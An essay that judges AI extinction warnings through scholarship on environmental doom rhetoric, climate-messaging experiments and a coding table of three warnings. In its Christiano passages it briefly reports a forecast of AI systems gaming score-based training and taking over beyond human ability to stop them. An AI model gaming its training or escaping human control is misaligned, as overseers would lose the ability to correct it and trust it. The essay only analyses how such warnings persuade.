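# Judging AI extinction warnings by the study of environmental doom rhetoric

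## What scholars found in environmental warnings of doom

An AI extinction warning is a public statement that advanced artificial intelligence may kill all or nearly all people. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence warning of this kind, and many others have followed. Anyone who writes, signs or reports such a warning faces the practical question of whether this language moves people to reduce the danger or puts them off, which is separate from whether the warning is true. Environmentalists have used similar language since Rachel Carson attacked pesticides in *Silent Spring* (1962), and scholars of literature and rhetoric have studied its effects since the 1990s. Almost none of that work deals with AI, so applying it to AI warnings means arguing by analogy, and the analogy can fail.

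Apocalyptic rhetoric is persuasion that tells a story leading to a catastrophic end of the present world, whether or not the story is true. The term is used here without its everyday suggestion of exaggeration and empty talk. An astronomer who used an accurate forecast of an asteroid strike to persuade a government would be using apocalyptic rhetoric.

Ecocriticism is the study of how literature and other texts represent nature and environmental harm. In *Ecocriticism*, the literary critic Greg Garrard (2004) uses a distinction from the philosopher John Passmore to explain what the field can contribute. A "problem in ecology" is a scientific question, such as how much of the insecticide DDT has got into wild birds and whether it kills them. An "ecological problem" is a feature of society's dealings with nature that people would like to be rid of. Carson needed biologists and toxicologists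 to show that DDT was present in amounts that poisoned wildlife. Arguing that it ought not to be there, and getting the press, the courts and politicians to fight about it, was a separate task, which ecocritics study. Garrard thinks they must ultimately defer to scientists on the science. If the same distinction is applied to AI, which Garrard does not do, critics can study how a technical worry becomes a public one, but they are not competent to judge the probability of extinction.

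### Apocalypse as a master metaphor

In the field's best-known sentence on the subject, Lawrence Buell, a professor of English at Harvard, called apocalypse "the single most powerful master metaphor" available to the environmental imagination of his time (*The Environmental Imagination*, 1995). A master metaphor here is an image that organises how a whole movement imagines its subject. Someone who pictures the planet through the Book of Revelation will look for signs and a deadline, and will tend to treat a dying lake, a hot summer and a growing population as parts of one approaching end. Garrard sees this effect even in the ordinary phrase "environmental crisis", which combines very different problems into one.

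Buell drew on *Silent Spring*, among other texts. He also considered satire, and remarked that apocalypse is hard to present seriously after *Doctor Strangelove*. Garrard finds the same apocalyptic image in Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), Al Gore's *Earth in the Balance* (1992), the poems of Robinson Jeffers and the pamphlets of the radical group Earth First!.

Buell based his judgement that apocalypse is the "most powerful metaphor" on reading books, which cannot show how many people changed their minds. He held that apocalyptic writers treat the fate of the world as depending on whether they rouse their readers' imaginations, which leaves open whether their approach worked. Three years later, in *Toxic Discourse*, Buell (1998) cited a poll that shows an issue can have imaginative force and still be a low political priority. In December 1996 pollsters asked two thousand Americans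 about priorities for Congress. Protecting the environment came thirteenth out of fourteen, with 26 percent calling it a top priority, against 57 percent each for improving schools and reducing crime. Yet 81 percent thought the environmental movement had had a good influence on the country's values. The poll does not isolate the effect of apocalyptic imagery, but it is a reason not to assume that the "most powerful metaphor" is also the most effective message.

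In the same essay, Buell gives evidence that alarm had a practical effect. In the late 1970s, residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built on a chemical dump, said that they were suffering abnormal rates of birth defects and illness. Television reports showed a boy cycling down a quiet suburban street while the voice-over contradicted the calm. Buell traces this way of showing a poisoned town back to Carson. He thinks such media images were crucial in tightening the rules on dumping and in helping communities block new waste sites, and that these two pressures together pushed companies to produce less waste. Some companies moved their operations abroad instead. The alarm therefore had an effect where people heard it, but part of the harm moved to people who had no say. Buell was not thinking of AI, but his case is a precedent for the familiar worry that alarm about AI in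 one country would shift development to another.

### A story told to prevent its own ending

In "Millennial Ecology", an essay in the collection *Green Culture* (1996), the rhetoricians M. Jimmie Killingsworth and Jacqueline Palmer asked what purpose apocalyptic stories about the environment served. They traced these stories from *Silent Spring* to global warming.

Scholars treat the environmental doom story as an answer to the story of progress, which industrial societies already told about their relation to nature. In that story, life improves as human control over nature grows. A list of side effects doesn't refute it, because further progress could always fix them later. In a doom story, the same growing control ends in disaster.

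The history in *Ecocriticism* supports this reading and extends it to well before Carson. Thomas Malthus wrote his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) against the philosopher William Godwin, who had predicted endless material and moral progress. Malthus supposed that an unchecked population doubles at regular intervals (1, 2, 4, 8) while food supply grows only by fixed steps (1, 2, 3, 4). After two and a quarter centuries, the ratio of people to food would be 512 to 10. Garrard calls the *Essay* basically anti-apocalyptic because Malthus expected hunger and misery to hold numbers down permanently, with no final crash, though later writers added one. Carson answered the utopian claims of agricultural scientists by arguing that the pesticides were dangerous because they worked so well.

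Killingsworth and Palmer defended Ehrlich, whose forecasts of mass famine had failed, by arguing that someone who writes a doom story to make people change course hopes to be wrong. The "aim is not to predict the future but to change it", they wrote of such books, and they argued that critics who check the scenarios against events have misread them. Ehrlich himself had labelled his scenarios as possibilities.

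Garrard rejects the defence, and his objection seems right. Classical rhetoric divides persuasion into the speaker's authority, the argument and the emotion. Ehrlich's authority came from being a scientist who could extrapolate from tested hypotheses. His readers were frightened because they thought a competent person was telling them what would happen. The fear therefore depends at least partly on checkable claims.

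Opponents have good reason to read a forecast literally. If the catastrophe has not arrived by the predicted date, they count the failure against the cause as well as the author. The economist Julian Simon and other critics of Ehrlich declared victory on these grounds, although chronic malnutrition was widespread and getting worse in parts of Africa during the same years. The author's possible replies are weak. An author who says that nobody should have taken the forecast literally concedes that readers had less reason to be afraid than they thought. To claim instead that the warning worked, the author needs evidence of what people did because of it and what would have happened otherwise. AI extinction warnings seem at least as vulnerable to this criticism, since many of their authors are AI researchers whose authority rests on knowing where the technology is going. This is an inference from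 the Ehrlich case that the environmental scholars did not draw.

It is harder to say whether doom language becomes more or less heated as a movement's standing changes. Two books fit the idea. In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich wrote as a lone prophet. Thirty years later, in *Betrayal of Science and Reason*, he and Anne Ehrlich wrote as spokesmen for nearly the whole scientific community, appended a list of scientific bodies that agreed with them, and reached out to loggers and miners. Garrard notes that the facts they presented had changed little while the tone had changed completely. But he attributes the change to the embarrassment of the earlier book, and one pair of authors is too little evidence to tell whether the tone softened because of a past mistake or because they had gained allies. Evidence against the idea comes from Frederick Buell (not Lawrence Buell), another historian of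 environmental crisis thinking, who observes that alarm continued and even deepened after the forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s had apparently failed, and long after environmentalism had become respectable.

임 (2024), writing in Korean, argues that ecological doom rhetoric has relied on shock from the beginning. 임 attributes the limits it now faces partly to its own character and partly to the unhappy course of ecological history since the 1960s.

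### The invented town in *Silent Spring*

Nearly everyone in this literature returns to Carson's *Silent Spring*. Its first chapter, "A Fable for Tomorrow", shows how carefully she distinguished story from forecast.

The fable opens in a pretty American town with prosperous farms, foxes in the hills and trout in the streams. Then a "strange blight" arrives. Chickens, cattle and sheep sicken and die, and one spring there is no birdsong. Carson at first lets the cause seem supernatural, with talk of an evil spell, but then writes, "The people had done it themselves." She tells the reader that the town does not exist, though it might easily have a thousand counterparts in America or elsewhere. As Garrard reads it, the rest of the book presents evidence that parts of the disaster were already happening all over the country, so that her town was a composite of smaller tragedies that scientists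 had documented by 1962.

Carson said immediately that she had made up the town, so nobody could discredit her by showing that it didn't exist. Readers could check the claims she did make. An AI extinction warning can use part of this method, since there are real incidents in which AI systems have behaved badly. But inferring extinction from those incidents is a much larger step than imagining one town with all the damage that several real towns had suffered, and it needs an argument beyond adding up the incidents.

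Americans' fear of radioactive fallout also helped Carson. The historian Ralph Lutts, whom Garrard quotes, points out that her description of pesticides matched what Americans already knew about fallout. Both were invisible, travelled great distances, built up in the body, and might cause cancers or birth defects years later. A writer who copies the form of her fable in another decade can't rely on that same fear.

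Carson was just as deliberate in how she portrayed people. Randy Harris, another rhetorician, found that she names and admires the scientists on her side but leaves the promoters of pesticides as faceless salesmen and bureaucrats. She puts industry's assurances, such as "safe dose", in quotation marks. The largest group in the book, though, is ordinary citizens. Alex Lockwood (2012) gives examples in *The Affective Legacy of Silent Spring*: a New England woman writes angrily to a newspaper about roadside spraying, sportsmen in Illinois report dead and dying birds, and residents alarmed by low-flying spray planes make nearly 800 calls to the police in an hour. In his account, Carson turned people's private feelings into a public grievance that identified who was to blame and what to demand.

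The chemical industry responded to Carson's *Silent Spring* by attacking its literary qualities, and its spokesmen implied that such writing could not be scientifically rigorous. In the 1930s her employer, the US Bureau of Fisheries, had already turned down one of her essays as too literary. The attack on *Silent Spring* missed the issue, because opening the book with a fable does not alter its toxicology. Garrard judged in 2004 that research had largely confirmed her scientific claims, though he saw no evidence at that point that DDT harmed humans.

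In 1970 President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their plans. In 1972 the new Environmental Protection Agency cancelled nearly all remaining uses of DDT in the United States. How much credit Carson deserves for these changes is open to dispute. The historian Douglas Brinkley named his history of the period *Silent Spring Revolution* and treats the 1970 act as its culminating event. The New Republic's review of that history, *The Problem With Silent Spring Environmentalism*, complains that Brinkley admires people in power so much that he treats Earth Day and the protests as secondary. Lockwood is confident that Carson changed policy, and he credits the way she organised anger. That is plausible, but ten years and a mass movement came between the fable and the DDT decision, and no one can know whether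 *Silent Spring* would have had the same effect if it had opened with a table of residue measurements.

Critics disagree about how hopeful Carson's book is. Lawrence Buell thought that Carson offers little hope of averting the catastrophe, because she presents the contamination as pervasive and mostly irreversible. Killingsworth and Palmer, in a later essay, found a tension between doom and hope in the book. They pointed to "the other road" that Carson offers, a practical programme of limited, targeted chemical use combined with biological control of pests. The text supports both readings, and a frightened reader might come away with either.

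### Whether doom language paralyses people

Scholars disagree about the whole genre as well as about that one book. In *Climate Change and the Apocalyptic Imagination*, Jonathan Moo lists the usual criticisms of apocalyptic accounts of climate change: they make wrong predictions on weak evidence, fail to motivate people, distract from present needs, and rest on a pre-modern religious picture of the world. The criticism about motivation is the most directly relevant to how to word a warning.

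One argument against calling climate change an apocalypse comes from the study of religion. The word "apocalypse" names an old kind of story. In Jewish and Christian versions, the world is in the grip of an evil larger than any human being, heavenly agents step in, the righteous escape and a new world begins. Human effort doesn't repair anything. A campaigner who says "climate apocalypse" means only that the danger is enormous, but listeners fill in the rest from the tradition, often without noticing. They may wait for a rescuer, perhaps an inventor or a government instead of an angel, or feel that nobody in particular is responsible. The secular version also usually leaves out the consoling part, the new world. On this argument, Greta Thunberg's "our house is on fire" is the better image, because everyone knows that water puts out a fire and fuel makes it worse.

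This is a good account of how a word could make people passive, but much weaker evidence that it does, because what audiences feel is inferred from the history of a genre. Carson is also a difficult case for this account, since a surge of activity followed her dire picture. Lockwood's comparison of environmental writers offers a possible explanation. He thinks that *Silent Spring* worked through anger, which is directed at something, and that Bill McKibben's *The End of Nature* (1989), a book on climate change influenced by Carson's, overuses sadness. McKibben writes as if the end has in a sense already happened, which leaves the reader little to do except grieve. If Lockwood is right, whether doom language demobilises people depends on which feeling the writer arouses and what the writer attaches it to, though his evidence is also a reading of texts.

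Defenders of doom language reply that it may be realistic. They argue that when the facts are terrible, a calm description misleads people about how much has to change, and that a movement can't win radical change by describing a moderate problem. Even those who make the argument from religion accept that the climate facts are dire. Moo also defends apocalypse as a way of reimagining the world that brings questions of value into the climate debate. Garrard, though critical of the genre, concedes that environmentalism seems to need it because it can galvanise activists, win over the undecided and perhaps influence governments.

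The appeal to realism is only as good as the evidence for the catastrophe. Garrard makes this point about the environment. He thought the scientific consensus of his day was grim but did not support a single, final end. The evidence for an AI catastrophe is disputed, and no study of rhetoric will settle it. Settling it would not answer the charge of paralysis either, because an accurate warning can still leave people feeling helpless. Garrard prefers a "comic" telling, in which people are mistaken and can still change the outcome, to a "tragic" one, in which the end is fixed. He suggests that people will take responsibility for the planet only if they imagine that it has a future. This is also a claim about how audiences respond, and he does not test it.

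## How to tell whether a warning leaves room for action

Garrard took his contrast between "tragic" and "comic" tellings from the rhetorician Stephen O'Leary, whose *Arguing the Apocalypse* (1994) presents a theory of how people persuade one another that the world is about to end. O'Leary had adapted the terms from Kenneth Burke, an American literary theorist. A comic telling need not be funny, and it can describe an enormous danger.

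In the tragic frame, time runs towards a settled conclusion, often past what O'Leary called "a date or temporal horizon beyond which human choice is superfluous". The plot needs a guilty party and moves towards a sacrifice. This leaves people little agency, meaning power to affect what happens as the text presents it, because they can only take sides or submit. The comic frame treats time as an open-ended series of episodes, and its plot moves towards the moment when people recognise their error. People therefore have real agency, though they may use it badly.

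Garrard illustrates this with an early Christian dispute. Hippolytus of Rome and others held that history was a "Great Week" of thousand-year days and that Christ would return 6,000 years after the Creation. They used the genealogies in the Bible to calculate the year. Augustine of Hippo mocked the arithmetic. He agreed that the end would come, but he thought nobody could know when, and that believers had to keep up their worldly duties in the meantime. So a writer can be sure a catastrophe is coming and still write about it comically, as long as people's actions in the meantime still matter.

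Many texts mix the two frames. *The Long View*, a review of O'Leary's book, finds both even in the Book of Revelation, where the followers of the Beast prosper and are then punished forever, while the saints suffer but all ends well for them.

### Signs of a closed ending in climate news

In 2009 the communication scholars Christina Foust and William Murphy applied O'Leary's frames to American news about global warming. They searched a database for articles from 1997, the year of the Kyoto climate treaty, to 2007. Each had to have "global warming" or "climate change" in the headline or opening paragraphs, and "catastrophe" anywhere in the text. They found 105 articles: 55 from the New York Times, 32 from the Washington Post, ten from Time magazine or its subsidiaries, and eight from USA Today.

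Foust and Murphy read "will" and "is" as presenting the outcome as settled, and "could" as leaving people space to limit the damage or adapt to it. An example of the first kind is the chemist James Lovelock's statement to the New York Times that a 14-degree rise "means roughly that most of life on the planet will have to move" towards the Arctic. Foust and Murphy also found a hybrid, which they called "if-will". One article reported that Greenland's ice sheet will probably begin to melt uncontrollably if the world warms by more than 3.6 degrees Fahrenheit. This wording leaves people a choice about whether the warming happens but presents the result as fixed if it does.

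Another sign is a compressed timescale. A columnist wrote that the fastest warming in the history of civilisation was already under way, which may suggest to readers that it is too late to act. Other writers gave no sense of the timescale, so a change spread over a century could seem to happen in a season. Foust and Murphy contrast these with an article about New York, whose author thought that permanent flooding was unlikely even in the lifetimes of readers' grandchildren and that a few extra inches of water would be manageable. They admit that this longer timescale may let careless readers dismiss the problem.

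They also noted that in the most tragic articles an outside force, typically a feedback loop in which warming causes more warming, takes control of events. Even the bland phrase "rise in temperatures" troubled them, because it leaves out the people who burned the fuel, and therefore anyone who might stop burning it.

Analogies can have a similar effect. The Washington Post ran a story about volcanoes that warmed the earth 250 million years ago and helped cause a mass extinction. Readers draw their own conclusion about the present from an event that nobody could have prevented.

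Finally, Foust and Murphy distinguished total endings from partial ones. A one-metre rise in sea level over 93 years would flood the deltas where millions of people live. That would be dreadful, but survivors could still act and would owe something to the displaced.

They make three recommendations:

- Connect the danger to things that different audiences already care about. Their example is energy independence, which might appeal to Americans who distrust environmentalists.
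- Give a clear time scale and avoid ultimatums such as "act in ten years or face an apocalypse".
- Begin the story with what people did, so that they appear as mistaken and able to correct the mistake.

They add that household changes should lead to collective and structural ones. They also worry that if only experts can interpret the signs, ordinary people may conclude that they can do nothing, or that someone will invent a technical fix.

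Foust and Murphy went further and declared the tragic frame ineffective, but their evidence is thin. They point out that the United States did almost nothing about emissions during the decade of coverage, but that inaction had many possible causes. They did not measure how the articles affected readers. They quote examples of both frames but don't count how many of the 105 articles used each. Selecting articles by the word "catastrophe" also favoured dire ones, as they partly acknowledge, so their sample can't show how common the tragic frame was in everyday reporting.

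Garrard finds characteristic features of tragic rhetoric in *Silent Spring*, where Carson writes with absolute authority, calls the contamination a "chain of evil" and says that it has already begun. Activism followed the book, which is further evidence against using these signs to predict how readers will respond. The signs are best used to describe what a text offers its readers. Experiments are needed to test whether tragic wording produces resignation.

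### When it helps to name an enemy

The rhetorician Steven Schwarze had already defended divisive language in "Environmental Melodrama" (2006). Melodrama sets heroes against villains. Schwarze argued that drawing sharp moral distinctions can be "a fitting response" where consensus has "obscured recognition of damaging material conditions and social injustices". For example, if a town's main employer is poisoning the water and the residents all think of the company as family, a story in which everyone has made mistakes would help the company avoid blame.

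Foust and Murphy reply that climate change affects every part of modern life, so a campaign needs as many allies as it can get and will lose some if it divides the public. Another critic in the same debate doubted that climate change has a villain clear enough for melodrama. But Foust and Murphy concede that the comic frame is also flawed, since it can win broad agreement by leaving the existing order alone, and they borrow a phrase to say that a comic writer should be "charitable, but not gullible".

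Schwarze seems right that division differs from fatalism, since a villain can be defeated and fate can't. Carson gave her readers opponents but also an alternative. A critic should therefore record whom a warning blames separately from whether it says the outcome can still change, and should not fault a warning merely for naming an opponent. The objection that there is no clear villain also looks weaker for AI than for climate change, because a handful of companies build the most advanced systems. But a slowdown would be easier with the cooperation of the people who work there, and they may not cooperate with someone who calls them evil.

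### Seven questions for an AI warning

Neither O'Leary nor Foust and Murphy applied their signs to these AI texts, so the checklist and the coding below are original to this report. The first five questions come from Foust and Murphy's signs, the sixth from O'Leary, and the last from the recommendations.

1. Certainty: will the catastrophe happen, could it happen, or will it happen if people do some particular thing?
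2. Time: how long do people have, and is there a point after which action is useless?
3. Cause: does the story start with human decisions or with a process that runs by itself?
4. Comparison: is the danger like something people have managed, or like something they could not affect?
5. Extent: is the ending total or partial?
6. Blame: are those responsible wicked or mistaken?
7. Action: who should do what?

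The three texts differ greatly in length. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement that researchers and executives signed in 2023. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for two decades. Paul Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped develop the standard method of training AI models on human ratings and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The table codes his warning as reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) for Forbes Australia.

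| | Center for AI Safety statement | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Christiano, in Forbes Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Open: "risk of extinction" | If-will: the title itself | Open: "a high risk of an AI takeover" |
| Time | No date | No date, but too late once someone "builds it" | "within the next three years", with some risk in "six to 12 months" |
| Cause | "AI", with no mention of its makers | A human act: someone "builds" it | Training that rewards high scores, then AI systems that game it |
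| Comparison | "pandemics and nuclear war" | Aztecs facing Spanish weapons | From Geoffrey Hinton, the host: a small child supervising "an extremely tough adult" |
| Extent | Total: "extinction" | Total: "everyone dies" | Loss of human control, with no death toll |
| Blame | Nobody | Mostly error: AI as "an alchemy, not a science" | Mostly error |
| Action | "Mitigating", by nobody in particular | "Shut it down", by international agreement | None |

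The question about extent does little to distinguish these texts, because the ending in an extinction warning is total by definition. Foust and Murphy's comic articles on climate change offered people two ways to act, by reducing the warming or by adapting to it. People can't adapt to extinction, so a writer who believes in it can offer only prevention.

The 2023 statement has an open ending largely because it is so short. Its signatories wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That comparison is good by Foust and Murphy's standards, since governments already work on both dangers and many people fear them. But the statement also shows that a text can avoid every sign of tragedy and still offer hardly any agency. It does not say who should do the mitigating, or how, so a reader who agreed with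 every word would still not know what to ask for.

Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the if-will form that Foust and Murphy describe, with "dies" in place of "will die". It links a human choice to a fixed result. The condition in the Greenland example was a temperature, the combined effect of billions of people's behaviour. Here it is a deliberate act that identifiable people could decide against. In that respect the title leaves more room for action than its grim tone suggests. But "anyone" makes the condition hard to prevent. One company's restraint achieves nothing if another goes ahead, so only collective action can work, which is why they want an international ban. Their last chapter suggests things for politicians, journalists and ordinary readers to do.

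Christiano's warning is the most instructive of the three because reporters presented it so differently. Field's readers learned that a takeover may be close and that society is not prepared for it, but not what anyone could do, though Christiano had said a good deal about that. Gibbs (2026), in Newsweek's *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reported that Christiano wanted developers to slow down immediately, which he said meant "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models" while they built better safeguards. Gibbs also reported Christiano's view that companies don't slow down because each reasons that if it stops, someone else will carry on. This is a comic account of blame in O'Leary's sense, in which people are caught in a bad situation that they help to maintain.

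The forecast was also conditional. *Driverless*, a newsletter essay that quotes the opening lecture at length, reports that Christiano put the chance of takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026). He hoped governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would remain very high even then. In a podcast interview a week later, he said that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft, which might take six to twelve months (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He thought a pause was reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Patel (2026), the interviewer, noted in his introduction to *Paul Christiano* that the forecast of superintelligence within a year assumed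 no slowdown.

Christiano's warning, when coded from these fuller accounts, has a specific action, people to take it and a forecast that depends on what they do. It comes close to a tragedy when coded from Field's article alone. Even a sympathetic reporter can make an outcome that depends on action sound settled. Wells's subtitle has a top researcher saying that "AI will probably kill most of us", without the condition. Christiano's nearest statement in the essay was that an AI accident is the most likely reason that most people in the room will die. That could be true at well below even odds, as long as every other cause of death is even less likely. In September he had used "could" instead of "will", saying "Most people could die", as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

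Christiano shares some of the blame with reporters. He opened by announcing "the most important sentence" of his lecture, which made it the obvious one to quote. That sentence contained the risk and the three years but no remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares put their condition in the title, so anyone who quotes the title repeats the "if" along with the forecast. Anyone drafting a warning can do the same by putting the action and the danger into one sentence.

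Foust and Murphy's advice about ultimatums is harder to follow. Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which people who wanted to stop the AI systems would be as ineffective as an individual trying to stop the US military. This is O'Leary's horizon, the point beyond which choice is superfluous. It is part of what Christiano believes, so he can't soften it without changing his claim. But he can say how much is still possible before that point, as he did in the lectures.

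### The script that climate and AI share

In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) compares AI warnings with older stories about the end of the world. Thelot describes a religious plot in six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue, and a paradise. The essay matches each stage to current talk about AI, with the rescuer being the researcher who works out how to control AI.

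Thelot concludes that the resemblance makes the warnings "of less concern in the making of policy", but this does not follow, because a true warning and a false one can have the same plot. O'Leary himself cautioned in 1997 against "dismissing valid threats because they are couched in the form" of prophecy. The resemblance is also loose. Thelot takes the ideas of the flawed human body and the digital paradise largely from enthusiasts for AI, and neither appears in the 2023 statement or Christiano's warning.

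Mascareño (2024) compares climate change and AI directly in *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*. He argues that both debates draw on Greco-Roman and Judeo-Christian ideas of the end to present a catastrophe as inevitable and yet avoidable if people intervene now. This resembles Foust and Murphy's if-will form, extended from a sentence to a whole public debate. Mascareño argues that it gives present choices moral weight, makes political action legitimate and helps direct resources to the problem. He therefore treats the apocalyptic story as a way to mobilise people, whereas Foust and Murphy feared that its tragic version would make them give up. The two views are compatible if the audience hears that the catastrophe is avoidable, which in Christiano's case depended on the newspaper. Mascareño's argument is theoretical and does not measure how much the story mobilises people.

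He also thinks that the script has drawbacks even when it works. It simplifies complicated causes, encourages ritual responses in place of explanation and draws attention away from other possible futures. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows only two futures: nobody builds the machine, or everybody dies. If the claim is true, leaving out other futures is no more a fault than it would be in a warning about an asteroid. If it is false, readers who have accepted it may be badly prepared for the cases in between, such as an AI disaster that kills many people and leaves the rest to deal with it, or a slow loss of control with no single moment at which anyone built "it".

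## How to test whether extinction warnings persuade

Foust and Murphy predicted that tragic wording would make people give up. An experiment could test this, but the result would depend on what it measured. A warning can attract attention, change beliefs about the danger, build support for a policy, get people to share it, or lead them to do something that takes time or money. It may do one of these without doing another. For example, an AI extinction warning can make a reader more frightened without getting them to sign anything, or show someone who was already frightened which law to write to a senator about.

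Search data suggest that attention to AI extinction can rise without a matching rise in political interest. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, plotted Google searches from 2021 to 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when reporters covered a California teenager's suicide and the resulting lawsuit over a chatbot. But Google scales such charts to the highest peak, so one large spike makes smaller changes hard to see, and people can want regulation without searching for it.

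### Why a threat needs a remedy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. In 1992 the communication scholar Kim Witte published the best-known theory of how fear appeals work. She proposed that people first judge whether a threat is serious and likely to affect them, and ignore it if it isn't. If it is, they judge efficacy, meaning whether a response would work and whether they could carry it out. They try to control the danger if they think efficacy is high, and otherwise try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or resenting whoever raised it. A leaflet about lung cancer should therefore work better if it includes a stop-smoking clinic's phone number.

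Although Witte was not writing about AI, her theory points to a weakness in extinction warnings. Readers can't escape extinction by changing their own habits. They can only join others in trying to change what companies and governments do, so efficacy here means believing that a ban or a safety law would work and that their own support would help bring it about. The 2023 statement, which makes no specific demand, encourages neither belief.

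The theory's claim about remedies has better support than its claim about backfiring. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers covering about 27,000 people. Fear appeals had a modest positive effect on average, and a larger one when the message also told people what they could do. The team found no conditions in which fear appeals reliably backfired. But many of the papers dealt with health risks that people can reduce on their own, unlike the risk of extinction from AI, so the results are an uncertain guide to whether extinction warnings persuade.

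### What the climate experiments found

The most famous evidence against doom messages comes from two small experiments. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer argued in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) that dire news about global warming threatens people's belief that the world is just, which they protect by doubting the news. In one experiment, 97 students at Berkeley read an article that ended with either catastrophe or possible solutions. Those who believed most strongly in a just world became more sceptical after the dire ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one.

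The other experiment had 45 participants. As Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes it, half rearranged words into sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest formed sentences in which justice failed. Everyone then watched alarming videos about the climate. The group with the reassuring sentences was 29 percent more sceptical than the other group and 21 percent less willing to cut their carbon footprint.

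With about 22 people in each group, a few unusual participants could produce differences of that size. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), which Feinberg and Willer later wrote with Abeles and other colleagues, called the original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people. Even at face value, the Berkeley result does not count against frightening people as such, because both articles began with the same facts and only one offered a way out. The result therefore fits Witte's theory about as well as it fits the theory about justice.

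In "Fear Won't Do It" (2009), Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole drew on small British studies in which people discussed and sorted pictures of climate change. Frightening pictures held people's attention and made the issue seem important, but also left them feeling unable to do anything about it. Pictures connected with everyday life made them feel more capable. The researchers recorded how people said they felt and did not track what they did afterwards.

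Evidence that fear works has also proved fragile. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, repeated an experiment in which a threatening climate message had made young adults see more risk and intend more activism. With the same materials and a similar sample, neither effect recurred. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, ran five replications of three highly cited strategies on 3,216 people and found limited evidence that they persuaded anyone. In their larger test of the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans, six messages had significant effects. A small experiment on either side of the argument about doom deserves caution until someone repeats it.

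The most useful climate study for this question measured several outcomes. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) recruited 59,440 people in 63 countries and randomly assigned each to one of 11 interventions or to a control passage from *Great Expectations*. One intervention presented scientific facts about climate impacts in a "doom and gloom" style. The team measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a climate tip on social media. Participants could also earn the planting of up to eight real trees by searching pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit.

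The doom message increased sharing by 12.1 percent, more than any other intervention. But people who had read it earned fewer trees. It also appeared to reduce support for climate policies among people who began with low to moderate belief in climate change, although the team had to estimate that starting belief with a statistical model. The best intervention for policy support, writing a letter to a child who would read it decades later, raised it by only 2.6 points out of 100. An experimenter who had measured only sharing would have reached the opposite conclusion about the doom message from one who had measured only tree planting.

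Resignation might explain why participants planted fewer trees, as Vlasceanu and colleagues acknowledge, but so might impatience. The interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, and the tree task came at the end. When the team adjusted for time, five interventions appeared to increase planting, but the doom message was not one of them.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) showed 521 British adults doom headlines and ordinary climate headlines. The control group rated the doom headlines 4.40 out of 7 for manipulativeness and the ordinary ones 3.31. People who found the doom headlines most manipulative also intended to do the least for the environment, and the team concluded that communicators should reconsider using doom to mobilise people.

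The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that the suspicion caused the inaction. The other half of the participants first watched a video about emotional manipulation, which raised their rating of how manipulative doom headlines were by almost a point. If suspicion reduced intentions at the rate the correlation implies, intentions should have dropped by about 0.12 on a five-point scale. Instead, the average was 3.32 in that group and 3.28 in the control group. Perhaps people who care less about the climate are quicker to call a headline manipulative.

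Evidence for emphasising efficacy is more encouraging. *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 interventions on 31,324 US residents and measured public, political and financial advocacy, which is closer to what an AI campaign needs than recycling or tree planting. The most consistently effective intervention told people what they could achieve together and how good it feels to act. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points, but because it combined the two messages, it is impossible to say how much of the increase came from efficacy.

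Expert agreement, the main appeal of the 2023 AI statement, may be less persuasive. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports an experiment with 10,527 participants on the effect of telling people that scientists agree. The message considerably improved people's knowledge of what scientists think, but it changed their own beliefs only slightly and had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that scientists consider climate change a crisis made no difference. Experts disagree far more about AI extinction, so a list of signatures could have even less effect, though the experiment didn't test messages about AI.

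### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Critics often complain that AI extinction warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the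 New York Times so that the style would be the same across groups.

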